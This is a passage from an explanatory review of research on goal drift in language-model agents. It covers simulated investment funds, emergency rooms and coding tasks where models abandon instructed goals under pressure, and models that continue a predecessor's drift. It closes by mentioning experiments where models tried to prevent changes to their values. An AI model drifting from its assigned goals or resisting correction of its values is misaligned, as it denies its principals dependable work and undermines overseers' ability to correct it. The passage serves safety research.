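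Pihlakas proposes target ranges for bounded goals, such as biological needs, and diminishing returns for unlimited ones, such as profit. He thinks safety goals should usually allow small trade-offs, but with penalties that rise steeply the further the agent is from the target, so that an unlimited goal can't easily outweigh them. In another post, which Pihlakas and colleagues summarise, he argues that an agent with bounded goals has little reason to do anything extreme once it is within the target range. This holds only if the agent doesn't also have an unlimited goal, such as collecting as many stamps as possible.

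The proposal for language models is still a hypothesis. In *BioBlue*, the models read rewards of the right shape but didn't train on them, so the results provide little evidence about whether such training would work. The grid worlds are a more relevant test, and their results are discouraging. The rewards there penalised both shortage and excess, which made balance the best strategy, but the standard algorithms still failed to learn the ranges.

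### Giving in to pressure

Another group of experiments examines goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from the goal in its instructions over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, asked four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) to manage a simulated investment fund. The goal in the instructions was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each stock served only one of these goals, so the models couldn't pursue both with the same money.

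The models then spent thirty steps receiving messages that favoured the other goal, such as emails from unhappy stakeholders or news of a rival fund's success. None was a direct order to change goals. Arike and colleagues measured drift as the drop in the share of money in the right stocks compared with a run without pressure, so a drop from 80% to 60% counted as a drift of 0.2.

All four models drifted from their goals. When the instructions only stated the goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. Stressing that the stated goal was the model's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

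Neither goal was bounded, but a second experiment included a bounded one. The models had to pursue profits temporarily, for instance until the fund's assets passed $5 billion, and then switch to reducing emissions. Once the fund reached that figure, further profits had no purpose. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet still drifted substantially toward the profit goal after they had met it, and they drifted more the longer they had spent on it.

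The models were more likely to keep the old, profitable stocks than to buy new ones of the wrong kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps of pursuing profits, although it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random strings, the models drifted more as the number of meaningless replies grew. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier replies, although most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. The result also gives some support to the imitation explanation for *BioBlue*, since both models that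 overate were among these four.

### Newer models and inherited mistakes

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment experiment with GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. When emphatically instructed to maximise profits, these models hardly drifted in thirty steps under pressure, whereas GPT-4o mini still did.

Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them take over for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Versions that reason at length before they answer resisted it better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the record included a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned.

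Most of the other models in that last test recognised the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. This looks more like a failure to carry out the goal than a change of goal. Unclear instructions also accounted for some of the drift. GPT-5 mini, for example, followed the goal consistently only when it was told that the budget included the stocks it already held.

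The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the models had instructions to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones but were under pressure to put the sickest first. Most models that continued from a record of drift soon returned to following their instructions. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue may be easier than managing a portfolio.

Newer models have largely overcome the simplest form of goal drift. It is less clear whether they have also stopped overeating, because the February 2026 revision of *BioBlue* still covers only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that a fair test should include runs that begin with a history of bad choices as well as runs that start without one.

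### Which values win

Drift can also reveal what a model prefers. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming tasks to GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each test included an instruction that favoured one value over another, such as convenience over security, and code comments that argued for the opposite. The researchers also ran each test with the two values swapped.

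GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were more likely to abandon an instruction that went against privacy or security than one that protected them. The two models differed in which of these values had the most effect. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, gave up privacy for more useful data when under pressure. The violations tended to become more common as a session went on.

These tests can show which of two values a model tends to favor, but not the rate at which it would trade one for the other. Each choice was all or nothing, such as whether to anonymize a user's records. To find out whether a model treats a goal as bounded, experimenters would have to vary the amounts and see whether it would give up as much for an eleventh paperclip as for the tenth.

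### Instructions are not final goals

Writing a goal into a model's instructions doesn't make it a final goal, since the model may pursue it only because it was trained to follow instructions. If the model later neglects the goal, that may show only that it follows instructions unreliably. When the coding agents broke an instruction to protect privacy, they may even have been acting on the value they held more firmly.

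Arike and colleagues restrict their conclusions to goals given in instructions, and recommend studying the goals that models acquire in training. They mention earlier experiments by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues as a sign that such goals exist. In those experiments, language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being instructed to.
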